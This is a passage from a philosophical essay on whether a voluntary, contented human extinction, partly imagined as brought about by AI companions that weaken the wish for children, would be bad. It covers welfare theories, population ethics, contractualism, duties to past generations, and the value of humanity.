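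People might also refuse because they prefer whatever they are used to, which psychologists call status quo bias. To test this, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked American students to imagine that they were already in such a machine by mistake and could stay or leave. When he told them that they were really in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent chose to stay. When he said nothing about their real lives, 46 per cent did. When he told them that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, half did.

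Status quo bias probably explains some of the usual refusals, since far more people would stay in the machine than would enter it. But it can't explain why just over half of the students who knew nothing about their real lives chose to leave the only life they knew, apparently because it wasn't real.

Dan Weijers (2014) tried to remove the bias by asking people to advise a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with nearly all of his best experiences in the machine. He also told people to ignore the man's family and other responsibilities, because some people refuse Nozick's offer for the sake of such responsibilities. Their advice was split fairly evenly between the machine and reality, whereas a large majority refused the original offer. These studies make it harder to claim that nearly everyone thinks reality matters more than happiness, though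 they don't show that reality is worthless.

The same bias could affect a last generation. People who grew up in virtual worlds might refuse to leave them for a family because they were used to virtual life, just as people today refuse to enter Nozick's machine. Neither refusal is much evidence of which life is better.

In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers argues that virtual worlds are real and that people can live fully meaningful lives in them. Nozick's experience machine runs a program that its user chose beforehand, and deceives the user about what is happening. In a virtual world, by contrast, people can know where they are, make their own choices and meet other people. Two friends who talk there every day are real friends, and a song one of them writes there is a real song.

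This is a good defence of virtual worlds that people share, but a weaker defence of a world in which a man's wife and children are characters who feel nothing. His choices there are real, but nobody loves him back. If the characters were conscious, the relationships could be as real as any others. The best virtual life might still include no biological children, so even if Chalmers is right about how well people would live, that doesn't show that humanity should end this way.

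Lives can also go badly without any deception. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a pill that would replace a man's attachments with new ones and leave him better off by every general measure of subjective wellbeing. His beliefs about the world and his relationships would still be accurate, so the value of reality gives him no reason to refuse the pill. Anyone who thinks he has a reason to refuse must think that his existing attachments matter in themselves, as Stephen's love for Helen seems to.

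Uploading raises a different problem, because uploads could live a very long time. Parfit compares fifty wonderful years with an endless life that is only just worth living. If a wonderful year counts for 100 points and a barely worthwhile year for 1, the long life's total passes the short one's after 5,000 years. Parfit thinks the fifty years would still be the better life, and that he would probably prefer them whichever life he had. A contented upload might disagree after 6,000 years of mild pleasure, but it would be judging by preferences formed during that life.

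### What each theory of welfare says about contented people

A hedonist would say that Ruth is better off with the companion if she enjoys that life more, but people can be content with a life without enjoying it. If she came to want the companion more while liking it less, as some of Kirk and colleagues' participants did, a hedonist should doubt that the companion was good for her, even if she said she wanted nothing else.

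Desire theorists disagree about what counts as getting what one wants. According to what Parfit calls the Success Theory, a person's life goes better when their desires about their own life are fulfilled, whether or not they know it. Suppose a man wants his AI companion to love him and wrongly believes that it does, when in fact it feels nothing. By this theory, his life is worse than he thinks. If he knows that it feels nothing and doesn't mind, he has no unfulfilled desire, so by this theory nothing is wrong.

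A desire theorist could require people's preferences to be fully informed, but Rawls's grass-counter might pass that test. In Parfit's version, the man knows he could make great progress in mathematics but still prefers to count blades of grass. Sidgwick thought such cases refute the theory, and concluded that what is good for people is what they would desire if their desires were in harmony with reason. On this view, a defender of contented extinction would have to show that the last generation's desires were reasonable as well as satisfied.

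Objective-list theorists can say this directly. Parfit's examples of things that might be good for people include knowledge, developing one's abilities, and "having children and being a good parent", and his examples of bad things include being deceived or manipulated. So if a company manipulated Ruth into wanting a companion, something bad happened to her even if she was happier afterwards. But the list might also include friendship and achievement, so a childless life could still be very good, and better than an unhappy parent's.

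Parfit ends with a view that combines enjoyment with objective goods. On this view, what is good for people is to engage in worthwhile activities, such as learning or loving someone who loves them, while strongly wanting to. Pleasure in many other things has no value, and neither do worthwhile activities without any pleasure. This view fits the cases better than the simpler theories because it explains why the grass-counter's satisfaction isn't enough, and also why pushing people into having families they didn't want would do little good. By this standard, contented people who spend their lives on friendship, music and science would have good lives, but people who wanted only the next message from a companion that felt nothing would not.

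### What people's approval leaves open

Even if we trust people's judgement of their own lives, it doesn't follow that human extinction is good for them. They want humanity to end only in a welcomed ending, and even then, getting what they want may not benefit them.

Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease. He strongly wants the stranger to recover, and years later, without his knowledge, the stranger does. It is implausible that the recovery makes Parfit's own life go better, because his desire was about someone else's life. The wish for humanity to end is also mostly about the world, and the last person alive can have it fulfilled only by dying.

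There could be exceptions. Parfit thinks that if he worked hard to be a good parent and his children's lives went badly after his death because of his mistakes, a Success Theorist should say his own life had gone worse. By the same reasoning, a woman who devoted her life to bringing about a peaceful extinction might have a more successful life if it happened. But a general who devoted his life to an unjust conquest could benefit from winning in the same way, and that would not make the conquest good.

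Any benefit to the last generation could also be small. Even if everyone were like Ruth and we judged each life only by the preferences held in it, each person would gain one point, from 8 to 9. That figure leaves out the generations that would have followed, and theories of welfare don't determine whether their absence is a loss.

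## Is a welcomed ending bad because of the lives that are never lived?

Even if each member of the last generation gains a point of welfare by staying childless, later people might have had whole lives worth living. Philosophers disagree about whether the absence of those lives is a loss. This is a central dispute in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people. Philosophers often approach it by imagining an extinction that nobody suffers from or objects to, so that the horror of a war or plague doesn't influence the answer.

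### Extinction without violence or regret

In 2004 the philosopher Nils Holtug imagined that the last few people on Earth could either repopulate it or let humanity end by having no children. They will be equally happy either way. If they repopulate it, billions of people will have good lives, but perhaps one in every 100,000 will be miserable. Holtug used this case against the Asymmetry, the view that adding a miserable life makes an outcome worse while adding a happy life doesn't make it better. The Asymmetry seems to imply that extinction would be the better outcome, since only the miserable lives would count, and Holtug found that conclusion very hard to believe.

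Following Christopher Meacham, Knutsson (2015) replies that the case involves other things people care about. Someone might want the species, its traditions or its art to survive without thinking that extra happy lives improve the world. Knutsson imagines a small group who are the last speakers of an ancient language and the only guardians of the most beautiful landscape on Earth. Most of us would be sorry if they had no children, but that would be weak evidence that happy lives are valuable in themselves.

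Knutsson's solution is to compare outcomes in which humanity dies out either way. In one of his cases, the last 100 people can stop having children now, or humanity can continue for ten more generations of the same size before people lose interest in having children. The later ending adds about a thousand good lives but no great art or important knowledge. Knutsson quotes the Swedish philosopher Lars Bergström, who saw no great difference between 10 and 100 completely happy generations coming after us. In another case, humanity ends on the same date in both outcomes, but each generation has 100 people in one and 200 in the other.

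If the number of happy lives were all that mattered, a happy population twice as large would be twice as good. It is hard to feel that the difference matters that much, which suggests that much of our horror at extinction has another source. But our feelings are a poor guide to how much numbers matter. Few people would be twice as upset by a disaster that killed 200,000 people as by one that killed 100,000.

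Vinding also removes regret by imagining a world where everyone wants humanity to end. He recommends that anyone who uses extinction to show the value of happy lives use a case like this, and he thinks the argument then loses much of its force. Unlike Knutsson's cases, his doesn't exclude the loss of art and knowledge. That loss should make extinction seem worse, so if the ending still doesn't seem bad, Vinding's point is stronger.

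### One example and several verdicts

Suppose 10 billion people can either have no children and live at a welfare level of 80 each, or have children and live at 70. If they have children, 100 billion later people will live at 60. A life is worth living if its welfare is above 0. These numbers are invented to show where the main views differ.

| Measure | Ending | Continuing | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
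| Total welfare | 800 billion | 6,700 billion | Continuing |
| Average welfare | 80 | About 61 | Ending |
| Total above a critical level of 20 | 600 billion | 4,500 billion | Continuing |
| Total above a critical level of 65 | 150 billion | −450 billion | Ending |
| Effect on people who exist either way | 80 each | 70 each | Ending |

A critical level is the welfare a new life must exceed to add value. *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* (Mogensen, 2023) gives an outcome's value as Σ(*uᵢ* − *c*), summed over everyone who ever lives in it, where *uᵢ* is the welfare of person *i* and *c* is the critical level. When *c* is 0, this is the total view. In the example, the two outcomes are equally good when *c* is 59, and ending is better when *c* is higher.

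One reason to adopt a positive critical level is to avoid what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. On the total view, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. But with a critical level of 65, the 100 billion later people make the world worse, even though each has a life well worth living. A level that high is hard to accept when the existing people would be living at only 70.

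A different problem with the average view is that its answer depends on whose lives go into the average. Suppose we include 120 billion people who lived earlier at an average of 20. The overall average is then about 25 if humanity ends and about 40 if it continues, so continuing is better. The case for having children would then depend on how happy people were in ancient Egypt, which is odd.

On a person-affecting view, only the last row of the table matters, so ending is better. The contractualist argument in Finneron-Burns's *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017) likewise gives no weight to the births that extinction prevents.

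People's contentment makes little difference on the total view. Suppose the last generation hated being the last, so that each person's welfare was 40 instead of 80. The total for ending would fall from 800 billion to 400 billion, but continuing was already far better. Ending would be better only if each of the last people had welfare above 670.

On a person-affecting view, the same change would reverse the verdict, because existing people would be better off at 70 with children than at 40 without. It would also reverse the verdict on the simple average view. With a critical level of 65, ending would still be better, at −250 billion compared with −450 billion for continuing. Doubts about whether Ruth's companion is good for her therefore matter most to people who reject the total view. If contentment made the last generation's lives look more than 10 points better than they were, a person-affecting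 theorist should conclude that that generation would have been better off with children.

The example also leaves out animals, an omission Mogensen points out in the usual argument from the total view. American farms produced nearly 9 billion chickens for meat in 2007, or about 30 for each American. If each later person ate that many every year for 80 years, farmers would raise 2,400 chickens per person. Total welfare would then be higher if humanity ended, provided the average chicken's welfare was below about −0.025 on a scale where each later person's is 60.

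People disagree about whether these chickens' lives are bad at all, and later generations might stop eating meat. Mogensen also describes a version of the total view in which some goods in human lives, such as creativity and understanding, matter more than any amount of lesser pleasure or pain. Good human lives could then outweigh any number of slightly bad animal lives. Without that ranking, even someone who accepts the total view has to know how people would treat animals before deciding whether humanity's end would be a loss.

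### Does the Asymmetry favour extinction?

Many people find the Asymmetry intuitive. A couple who know that their child would live in constant agony have a strong reason not to conceive, but a couple whose child would be happy don't seem to do anything wrong by remaining childless. Suppose one in 100,000 of the later people in the example, a million people in total, would be miserable. If their misery counts against creating the later population and everyone else's happiness doesn't count in favor of it, it seems better for humanity to end, even if having children wouldn't make the existing people any worse off.

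Mogensen argues in *Do not go gentle* (2021) that this doesn't follow. This inference relies on the assumption that something bad and something neutral must add up to something bad, which people who accept the Asymmetry have good reason to reject.

The philosopher John Broome suggests that if happy lives are neutral, adding one makes the world neither better nor worse, but not exactly as good either. Philosophers call such outcomes incommensurate. If adding a happy life instead left the world exactly as good as before, a world in which the new person lived at wellbeing level 5 and a world in which she lived at level 6 would both be exactly as good as a world without her, and so exactly as good as each other. But the second world is better than the first, because she is better off and nobody else is affected. Broome rejects the idea that happy lives are neutral, partly because of its implications.

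Mogensen's argument compares three outcomes.

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok | Csaba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | Never exists | Never exists |
| Modest | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed | 5 | −1 | 5 |

Mixed is plausibly better than Modest, because Csaba gains 4 points while Beom-seok loses only 2. Small isn't better than Modest, because Modest differs from it only in adding two lives worth living. If Small were better than Mixed, it would also have to be better than Modest, which it isn't. So Small isn't better than Mixed, even though Mixed adds one life that isn't worth living and one happy life that is supposed to be neutral. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy", because it can swallow up bad things.

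The same reasoning raises a problem for the person-affecting verdict in the example. Imagine a meagre future in which the existing people stay at 80 but the 100 billion later people live at only 1. Continuing as first described is better than this meagre future, because 10 billion people are each 10 points worse off but 100 billion are each 59 points better off. If adding lives worth living is neutral, ending isn't better than the meagre future. So ending isn't better than continuing either, even though every existing person would be 10 points better off. A person-affecting theorist who still thinks ending is better must reject one of these steps.

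Mogensen finds a similar mistake in Benatar's argument that coming into existence is always a harm. Benatar holds that a life's pains count against starting it while its pleasures don't count in its favour, and he concludes that any life with some pain is worse than never existing. But he also accepts that a life of mild pleasure and no pain would be no worse than never existing. A life with great happiness and a little pain seems better than that mild life, and if it is, it can't be worse than never existing.

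Someone who gives special weight to suffering could reject the step from Modest to Mixed. Beom-seok's life at −1 is only slightly bad. If he were tortured all his life, many people would deny that Csaba's happiness made up for his suffering, however happy Csaba was. Anyone who thinks no number of happy people can compensate for one such life can still conclude that extinction would be better.

Mogensen's argument also doesn't help show that extinction would be worse, because, as he points out in his 2023 paper, greedy neutrality can also cancel out good things. If continuing would slightly benefit existing people or preserve something valuable such as science, the neutral lives that came with it could cancel out that advantage, leaving neither outcome better. So defenders of the Asymmetry can avoid recommending a welcomed ending, but they may have trouble saying what would be bad about it.

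### McMahan and Roberts on people who never exist

The philosopher Jeff McMahan named the Asymmetry in a 1981 review essay, *Problems of Population Theory*, and has since argued against it. In a 2024 paper he calls human extinction the worst outcome that could realistically happen. In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, Roberts (2025) sets out McMahan's argument and replies to it.

McMahan starts with Jonathan Glover's case of a pill that would give everyone alive the best life possible but make them all infertile. Roberts assigns existing people a well-being of 10 if everyone takes the pill and 8 if many refuse, in which case many later people will live at 10. McMahan says that if we think the outcome would be worse if everyone took the pill, the explanation must be about the people who could have had good lives. They matter for their own sakes, and not merely because their happiness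 would increase a total.

Roberts agrees that merely possible people matter and that a good life would benefit them. But she thinks McMahan needs a further premise, that missing out on existence counts against an outcome in the same way as other losses. She rejects that premise and defends what she calls the loss distinction thesis, that a person's loss counts against an outcome only if that person exists in it at some time. On this view, a neglected child's loss counts because she exists and is worse off than she could have been, but if her parents never have her, there is nobody in that outcome whose loss could count.

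McMahan replies that if the misery a child would suffer is a reason not to create her, the happiness she would enjoy should be a reason to create her. Roberts answers that the two cases differ in the way that matters under her thesis. The miserable child exists in the outcome where she suffers, but the happy child doesn't exist in the outcome where she misses out. This doesn't prove the thesis, but it shows that McMahan can't refute it just by pointing out that the cases are similar.

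To support the thesis, Roberts imagines holding a bobcat kitten that will suffer terribly unless she helps it. She says that breeding a new, happy kitten, or even twenty, wouldn't make up for leaving this one to suffer. Most people would probably agree. But rescuing twenty other kittens that we could have rescued anyway wouldn't make up for abandoning this one either, and nobody concludes that those twenty don't matter. The example supports the view that we owe something to the kitten in front of us more strongly than it supports the view that new happy lives add nothing.

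McMahan also asks whether we may populate a distant planet, knowing that most of its people will have good lives and a small proportion will have terrible ones. He thinks the Asymmetry would forbid this, because only the terrible lives would count. Roberts agrees that forbidding it would be the wrong answer, but thinks she can avoid it. Before anyone exists, each possible person in the example has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a bad life (−50) and otherwise gets a good one (60), so the expected value is almost 60. Parents may take a gamble like that on behalf of a child who already exists, so she thinks we may take it for people we create.

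A parent who gambles on having one child will probably not harm anybody, whereas a generation that creates 100 billion people can be practically certain that about a million of them will be miserable. Roberts accepts that a world with those miserable people is worse than one where none of the 100 billion exist. So on her view, people are allowed to knowingly choose what will almost certainly be the worse outcome. This makes the permission to continue humanity look less secure than she suggests, though it isn't a contradiction.

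Roberts also holds that adding a happy person is neutral only if no available outcome would be better still for that person. In the example, the meagre future wouldn't be neutral if the later people could have lived at 60 instead, so ending could be better than it. She can therefore reject the step in Mogensen's argument that led to greedy neutrality. The drawback is that whether ending is better than the meagre future depends on whether a third outcome is available.

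McMahan doesn't claim to have solved the problem. At the end of his paper, in a passage Roberts quotes, he says that if the reason to create happy people is weak, so is the reason to avoid extinction. But if the reason to create happy people is strong, he says, people have a duty to have children much more often than most of us would accept.

He may be able to escape part of this dilemma. When the population is large, one more child might make little difference to how many people ever live, because land and resources limit population growth. But if only 40,000 people are still having children, nearly all future lives may depend on them. Weak reasons to create each happy life could then add up to a strong reason for some people to keep humanity going. If the welfare of later people in the example counted for only a thirtieth as much as that of existing people, it would still be worth 200 billion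 points, twice what the existing people would give up. Volunteers could meet such a duty without every couple taking part.

### Would it justify forcing people to have children?

Vinding's main argument is a dilemma for people who think it very important to create happy lives. In his hypothetical world, a large, happy future population can exist only if someone presses a button that forces everyone to have children. In a harsher version, the button also makes existing people, but not later generations, suffer intensely for a significant part of their lives.

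Anyone who would press the button must accept that it is right to force people to procreate and, in the harsher version, to make them suffer too. Refusing to press it seems to imply that respecting one generation's wishes matters more than creating countless happy generations. Vinding concludes that either answer casts doubt on the importance of creating happy lives for their own sake.

On the total view, pressing is much better. If the harsher button reduced existing people's welfare from 80 to −20, they would lose 1,000 billion points between them, but the later people would still add 6,000 billion. Total welfare would be 5,800 billion if the button were pressed and 800 billion if it weren't. A classical utilitarian, who thinks the right act is always the one that produces the most welfare, therefore has to press it. He could object that real coercion would cause fear and resentment for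 centuries, but Vinding can stipulate that it wouldn't.

Non-consequentialists can also answer that an outcome can be worse even if it would be wrong to use force to avoid it. A surgeon may not take a healthy man's organs to save five patients, but it doesn't follow that their lives are unimportant. In his 2023 paper, Mogensen likewise separates how good an outcome is from what we should do. He assumes that the first has some bearing on the second, but leaves open whether other things matter too.

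The same distinction applies to milder duties. In *The Morality of Causing People to Exist*, McMahan observes that most of us don't think we must have children just because their lives would be worth living. We don't think we must give a kidney to a stranger either, but it would still be better for the stranger to get one.

This reply succeeds only if people would also refuse to use force for other great benefits. Suppose the harsher button saved 100 billion people already living on another planet instead of creating 100 billion new ones. Someone who still wouldn't press it has a very strict rule against force, so their refusal in Vinding's case shows nothing in particular about happy lives. But many people think such rules can be broken when enough is at stake. If they would press the button to save 100 billion people but not to create them, they value new lives less than existing ones,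 as Vinding suspects.

Another way to test the reply is to remove force from the case. Suppose a machine could create the later population on an empty planet from stored cells that no living person had a claim to. Nobody would have to bear or raise a child, though everyone in Vinding's world would still prefer humanity to end. If people object to the button only because it forces pregnancy, they should be willing to use the machine. If they refuse, they must think either that one generation's wishes about the universe after their death outweigh 100 billion good lives, or that those lives add little value.

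In a contented extinction caused by AI, the button could instead restore the wish for children that AI had weakened. People would then have families willingly, though they hadn't agreed to the change. If a company had secretly removed the wish, restoring it might be closer to returning stolen property than to brainwashing. But people who grew up without the wish never had it taken from them, and secretly giving it to them would be the same kind of manipulation that made the choice not to have children suspect.

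The dilemma is therefore a serious problem for classical utilitarians, but it doesn't show that a welcomed ending is no worse than a happy future. *Puzzles for Everyone* points out that every view in population ethics has some unattractive implication, so critics also need to show that an alternative does better. To defend his own alternative, Vinding would have to explain why it doesn't matter whether trillions of people get to enjoy their lives.

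### What the public thinks

Many of these arguments rely on intuitions, so it is useful to know how widely people share them. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked 183 Americans about human extinction, and 78 per cent thought it would be bad. The respondents were much less sure whether a new happy person makes the world better. Their average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 7 (definitely).

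The researchers then tested Parfit's comparison between a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone and one that kills everyone. They asked 1,251 British people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, were asked whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The researchers classed people who chose the second and third as finding extinction uniquely bad.

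Each participant saw one of five versions, chosen at random. A later replication included 855 Americans. The table shows the share who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking.

| Version | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| The catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% |
| It kills zebras instead | 44% | 35% |
| It makes people sterile instead | 47% | 29% |
| It kills people, with a reminder to consider the long term | 50% | 39% |
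| It kills people, and survivors' descendants would have a wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

The sterilisation version comes closest to a contented extinction. In Britain it raised the share who found extinction uniquely bad from 23 to 47 per cent. In America the rise from 19 to 29 per cent was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.059). Across both samples, the figures are about 22 and 39 per cent, so there is probably an effect, though it may be smaller than in the British sample.

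Participants judged which of two differences was greater, so these results don't mean that they thought sterilising everyone was worse than killing everyone. Making 80 per cent of people sterile is much less terrible than killing them, and that alone would make the step from 80 to 100 per cent seem larger by comparison. The catastrophe also sterilised people without their consent, so participants may have been thinking of couples who longed for children.

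The description of a wonderful future had the largest effect, which suggests that many people care about how good later lives would be. But the people who read it were also told that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Knutsson warned about this kind of mixture, which makes it hard to tell how much of the effect came from the happy lives.

Later surveys found similar attitudes to extinction in general. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) report that between 66 and 70 per cent of people in two American samples and one Chinese sample thought extinction within about a century would be bad. Between 7 and 9 per cent thought it would be good, and the rest thought it neither. On average, people in the American samples thought even a painless extinction would be bad, though less bad than a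 painful one.

Coleman and colleagues didn't repeat the sterilisation question, and most of their participants had imagined a catastrophe with great suffering. Neither research team asked about an extinction that everyone had chosen. The loss of all human progress was among the reasons that participants endorsed most strongly, and it could make extinction bad even if creating happy people had no value in itself.

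## Does a welcomed ending wrong anyone or destroy something of value?

Someone who thinks nothing is lost when possible people are never born can still object to a welcomed ending. It might wrong somebody, or it might destroy something whose worth isn't measured in happiness, such as humanity itself or the long project of science. A plague that killed everyone would plainly do both. It is less clear that either objection applies when people die at the usual age and are glad to be the last generation.

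### What the last generation could complain about

Finneron-Burns's contractualism, which judges acts by principles that no one could reasonably reject, comes from T. M. Scanlon. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek 2019) describes two limits Scanlon sets on people's reasons for rejecting a principle. The reasons must belong to individuals, so a million people with mild headaches can't combine their complaints to outweigh one person's agony. People also can't appeal to purely impersonal values. If a company wants to flood a canyon, a hiker can object that she would miss it, but not that the world would be worse without it.

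Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why human extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilisation, make existing people suffer or die, and cause them psychological trauma. She thinks a contractualist can accept only the last two, because people who never exist can't reject a principle, and the end of civilisation is an impersonal loss unless somebody minds it.

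So her verdict depends heavily on how humanity ends. If someone steered an asteroid into the Earth, the people it killed could object. If someone released a virus that made everyone infertile, nobody would die early, but couples who longed for children could object to the grief it caused them. If everyone had lost that longing before births stopped, nobody would have either complaint, and a contractualist of this kind would not object to the extinction itself.

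A contractualist could still object to how people came to be content. Suppose a company secretly designed its AI companions to weaken the wish for children. A woman who had been planning a family could reasonably reject any principle that allowed this, because it would let strangers decide what she lives for. Her objection would hold even if she were happy afterwards, because contractualism concerns what people could reasonably reject, whether or not they resent it. Similarly, a patient has a complaint if medical students practise on her while she is unconscious and without her permission, even if she never finds out and wouldn't have minded.

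But this wrong has little to do with extinction. It would be just as serious if the company had done it to only one woman and humanity had flourished for another million years. If she had understood the change and asked for it, she would have no complaint.

People born later have fewer grounds for complaint. A man who grew up in a world of AI companions would probably not exist if nobody had invented them, because different couples would have met and had different children. He therefore can't say the invention made him worse off, though he can object to what a company did to him after he was born, such as training his childhood companion to discourage him from making friends. Under contractualism, then, much of what might lead to a contented extinction can be wrong even if the extinction itself is not.

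### Complaints from people who never exist

Beard and Kaczmarek think Finneron-Burns dismisses possible people too quickly. She argues that wronging someone means failing to take their interests into account, and that a principle can burden only people who exist at some time. If a couple follow a principle that lets them not have children, there is no child for it to burden. She adds that existence isn't an interest, because people must exist before they can have interests.

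Beard and Kaczmarek reply that people have an interest in receiving benefits as well as in avoiding burdens. They rely on Parfit's argument, in a paper published after his death in 2017, that coming into existence can be good for a person without being better for her than never existing. On his view, one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less. A couple who choose not to have a child therefore turn down an outcome that would have been good for someone. Beard and Kaczmarek argue that the interests this person would have if she existed could be grounds for rejecting the principle.

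Beard and Kaczmarek also suspect that Finneron-Burns would agree that we wrong a child by creating her to live in agony. If so, the child has an interest in what her life is like, not in existence as such, and they see no reason why a good life shouldn't count too. Finneron-Burns can answer, as Roberts does, that a child who is never created doesn't exist to suffer a loss, while the child in agony does. Beard and Kaczmarek don't refute this, but they deny that it has to settle what contractualists care about.

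Finneron-Burns also worries that admitting these claims would make almost everything wrong. Catching a later train can affect when a couple conceive, and so which child they have. If each possible child had a strong claim to exist, somebody could reject nearly any principle. Beard and Kaczmarek answer that claims to exist needn't be as strong as other claims. We could give priority to existing people's claims to be better off, even when someone who would otherwise never live would benefit much more.

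That answer makes contentment relevant again. The people who might have been born would miss just as much whether their would-be parents were happy or miserable without them. But if existing people's claims come first, it matters how much they would give up by having children. A woman who dreads pregnancy has a strong claim not to go through it. The claim is weaker for a couple who would enjoy family life nearly as much as their present life, though they may still have a right to decide for themselves.

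Beard and Kaczmarek call it legitimate for contractualists to deny claims of this kind. They have found a gap in the argument that a welcomed ending wrongs nobody, but they haven't shown that such an ending wrongs the unborn.

### What the living owe the dead

In *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, Kaczmarek and Beard argue that humanity would wrong its forebears by causing its own extinction, even if the decision were unanimous. Many of those forebears gave up their comfort or their lives for the good of posterity, and Kaczmarek and Beard think extinction would make those sacrifices less worthwhile.

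Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, restate the principle behind this. Suppose someone makes a great sacrifice beyond her duty because she reasonably judges that it will enable others to achieve a greater good. If they then fail to promote that good, they wrong her, even if this leaves her no worse off. A doctor who died while testing a vaccine can no longer be harmed, but on this account we would wrong her by letting the vaccine go to waste.

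In *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), Finneron-Burns objects that the idea of realising a sacrifice's benefits is ambiguous. A woman might spend her life draining a marsh so that her village can grow food, and the villagers might farm the land for two centuries and then die out peacefully. They have realised the benefit in the sense that the land fed everyone who needed it, but they have wasted some of it in the sense that the land could have fed many more generations. Only the second sense supports a duty to continue, and it seems to depend on the claim that being born to eat the food would benefit people who would otherwise never exist. Finneron-Burns's other main criticism is that Kaczmarek and Beard haven't justified assuming that such benefits exist or that they matter.

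Even if people have duties to past generations because of their sacrifices, it is hard to say when those duties would be fulfilled. If each generation had to make its ancestors' sacrifices as worthwhile as possible, none could ever stop having children. A generation that had children mainly for the sake of the dead would be making a sacrifice for posterity, which would add to what its successors owed. Ordinary gratitude has limits. If a mother works nights to put her daughter through medical school, the daughter owes her something, but few people think she owes her mother forty years as a doctor.

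The agreement of everyone alive doesn't answer this objection, because the dead had no say. Their descendants' contentment may answer part of it. Many people who made sacrifices for their children wanted them to be safe and happy and to live as they chose, and a contented last generation would have all of that. Others wanted their faith or nation to endure, and that hope would fail however pleasant the ending was. The objection is also weaker if people chose for themselves to be childless, since an ancestor who died for her descendants' freedom would hardly be satisfied if a company had designed their wishes.

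### Humanity as something valuable for its own sake

A welcomed ending might be a great loss even if it wronged nobody, living or dead. Johann Frick argues in *On the survival of humanity* (2017) that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. In his view, the appropriate response to that value is to try to sustain humanity into the future. Someone can want this without wanting as many happy lives as possible, just as a man who loves his village can want it to survive without wanting there to be more villages.

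Frick doesn't appeal to the number of happy lives, partly because of an example from Broome about road safety. The people a safer road saves will have descendants whose total wellbeing will far exceed their own, yet we ignore those descendants when we judge whether the road is worth the money. Frick takes this as a sign that we don't regard extra happy lives as a gain. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest that we ignore the descendants because we know so little about them. They point out that we do count future people when we can foresee our effect on them, as in research to prevent inherited diseases.

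Whether contentment matters on Frick's view depends on what humanity's value is like. If it is like the value of a great painting, contentment makes no difference. A family that tires of a Vermeer and lets it rot in the attic destroys as much as one that grieves over the damage. But humanity is made up of people, and valuing a person for her own sake includes respecting what she wants. We can think a friend irreplaceable and still accept her decision to refuse life-prolonging treatment.

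If humanity is like a friend who can refuse treatment, it could end in a way that is consistent with valuing it. Almost everyone would have to agree, and the decision would have to be their own, but humanity can't decide as a single person can. A generation that wanted to end because AI had reshaped its wishes would be like a friend who refused treatment after someone had drugged her. Even if the decision were free, something of value would be lost, as it is when a friend dies.

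Handfield's *A good exit* discusses a related idea from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought we have reason to keep particular valuable things even when we could replace them with something better. This would explain why someone might regret the end of human languages and customs even if superior beings took over. Cohen admitted that other considerations can override this reason. Frick's claim also needs an account of how much it should weigh, since people can agree that humanity is valuable in itself and still disagree about what anyone must give up to keep it going.

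### If nobody minds being last

In his 2013 book *Death and the Afterlife*, Samuel Scheffler starts from how people would react to the prospect of human extinction. He asks readers to imagine that they will live to a normal age but know that the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. He also considers the world of *The Children of Men*, where people have become infertile but nobody dies early. He expects that most of us would be dismayed in both cases and lose interest in many of the things we now do. A cancer researcher, for example, might see little point in work that would take decades to help anyone.

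In a passage quoted in Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler concludes that, in a specific sense, our own survival matters less to us than the survival of the human race. We know we will die and still find plenty worth doing, but the imminent end of humanity would be a much greater threat to our ability to treat anything as mattering.

In a contented extinction, people hear the same news without dismay. They may care only about things that don't need a future, such as swimming, card games and conversation with friends, which are no worse if nobody will do them again. Or they may have given up everything that did need a future, such as studying slow-developing diseases or planting oak trees. In that case they have lost the same activities as the people in Scheffler's disaster, but without the distress. They may also carry on with such work without noticing that it can no longer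 achieve its purpose, in which case their contentment rests on a mistake.

The answer depends largely on whether dismay at extinction is itself the harm or only a sign of it. Handfield notes that having a future may matter, not just believing in one. If so, engineering away the dismay would leave the harm untreated, like giving someone painkillers for a broken leg. But if a future matters to people only because they care about it, losing it doesn't harm them once they stop caring. Scheffler's argument starts from how we would react to humanity's end, so it supports fewer conclusions about people who react differently.

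Scheffler can reply that earlier reactions are also evidence, since people who now have no wish for successors may once have had one, or their parents may have. If people lost the wish after thinking hard about it, their later reaction deserves at least as much trust. But if a product removed the wish without giving them any reason to drop it, their calm is evidence of the product's effect and very little evidence about whether the future matters. So on Scheffler's view, a contented ending could be much less bad than extinction by asteroid, but how much less depends on why people are content and what they have stopped doing.

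Earlier generations can also suffer the loss. Handfield observes that he would lose more if people gave up philosophy shortly after his death than Plato would, because Plato's work has already had its influence. Ruth's mother may have spent thirty years keeping a choir going or teaching a minority language. If Ruth's generation is content to let these things end, that doesn't comfort her mother. That doesn't mean Ruth wrongs her by having no children, but a decline can be sad for the people who live through its beginning, even if everyone at the end is cheerful.

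### Leaving the work half done

Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, points out that Scheffler's account is mostly about preserving what people already value, so someone who held it could be satisfied with a culture that never changed again. Knutzen develops a different idea from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who felt in 1978 that it would be a shame if humanity ended soon, because some of its long-term endeavours were unfinished.

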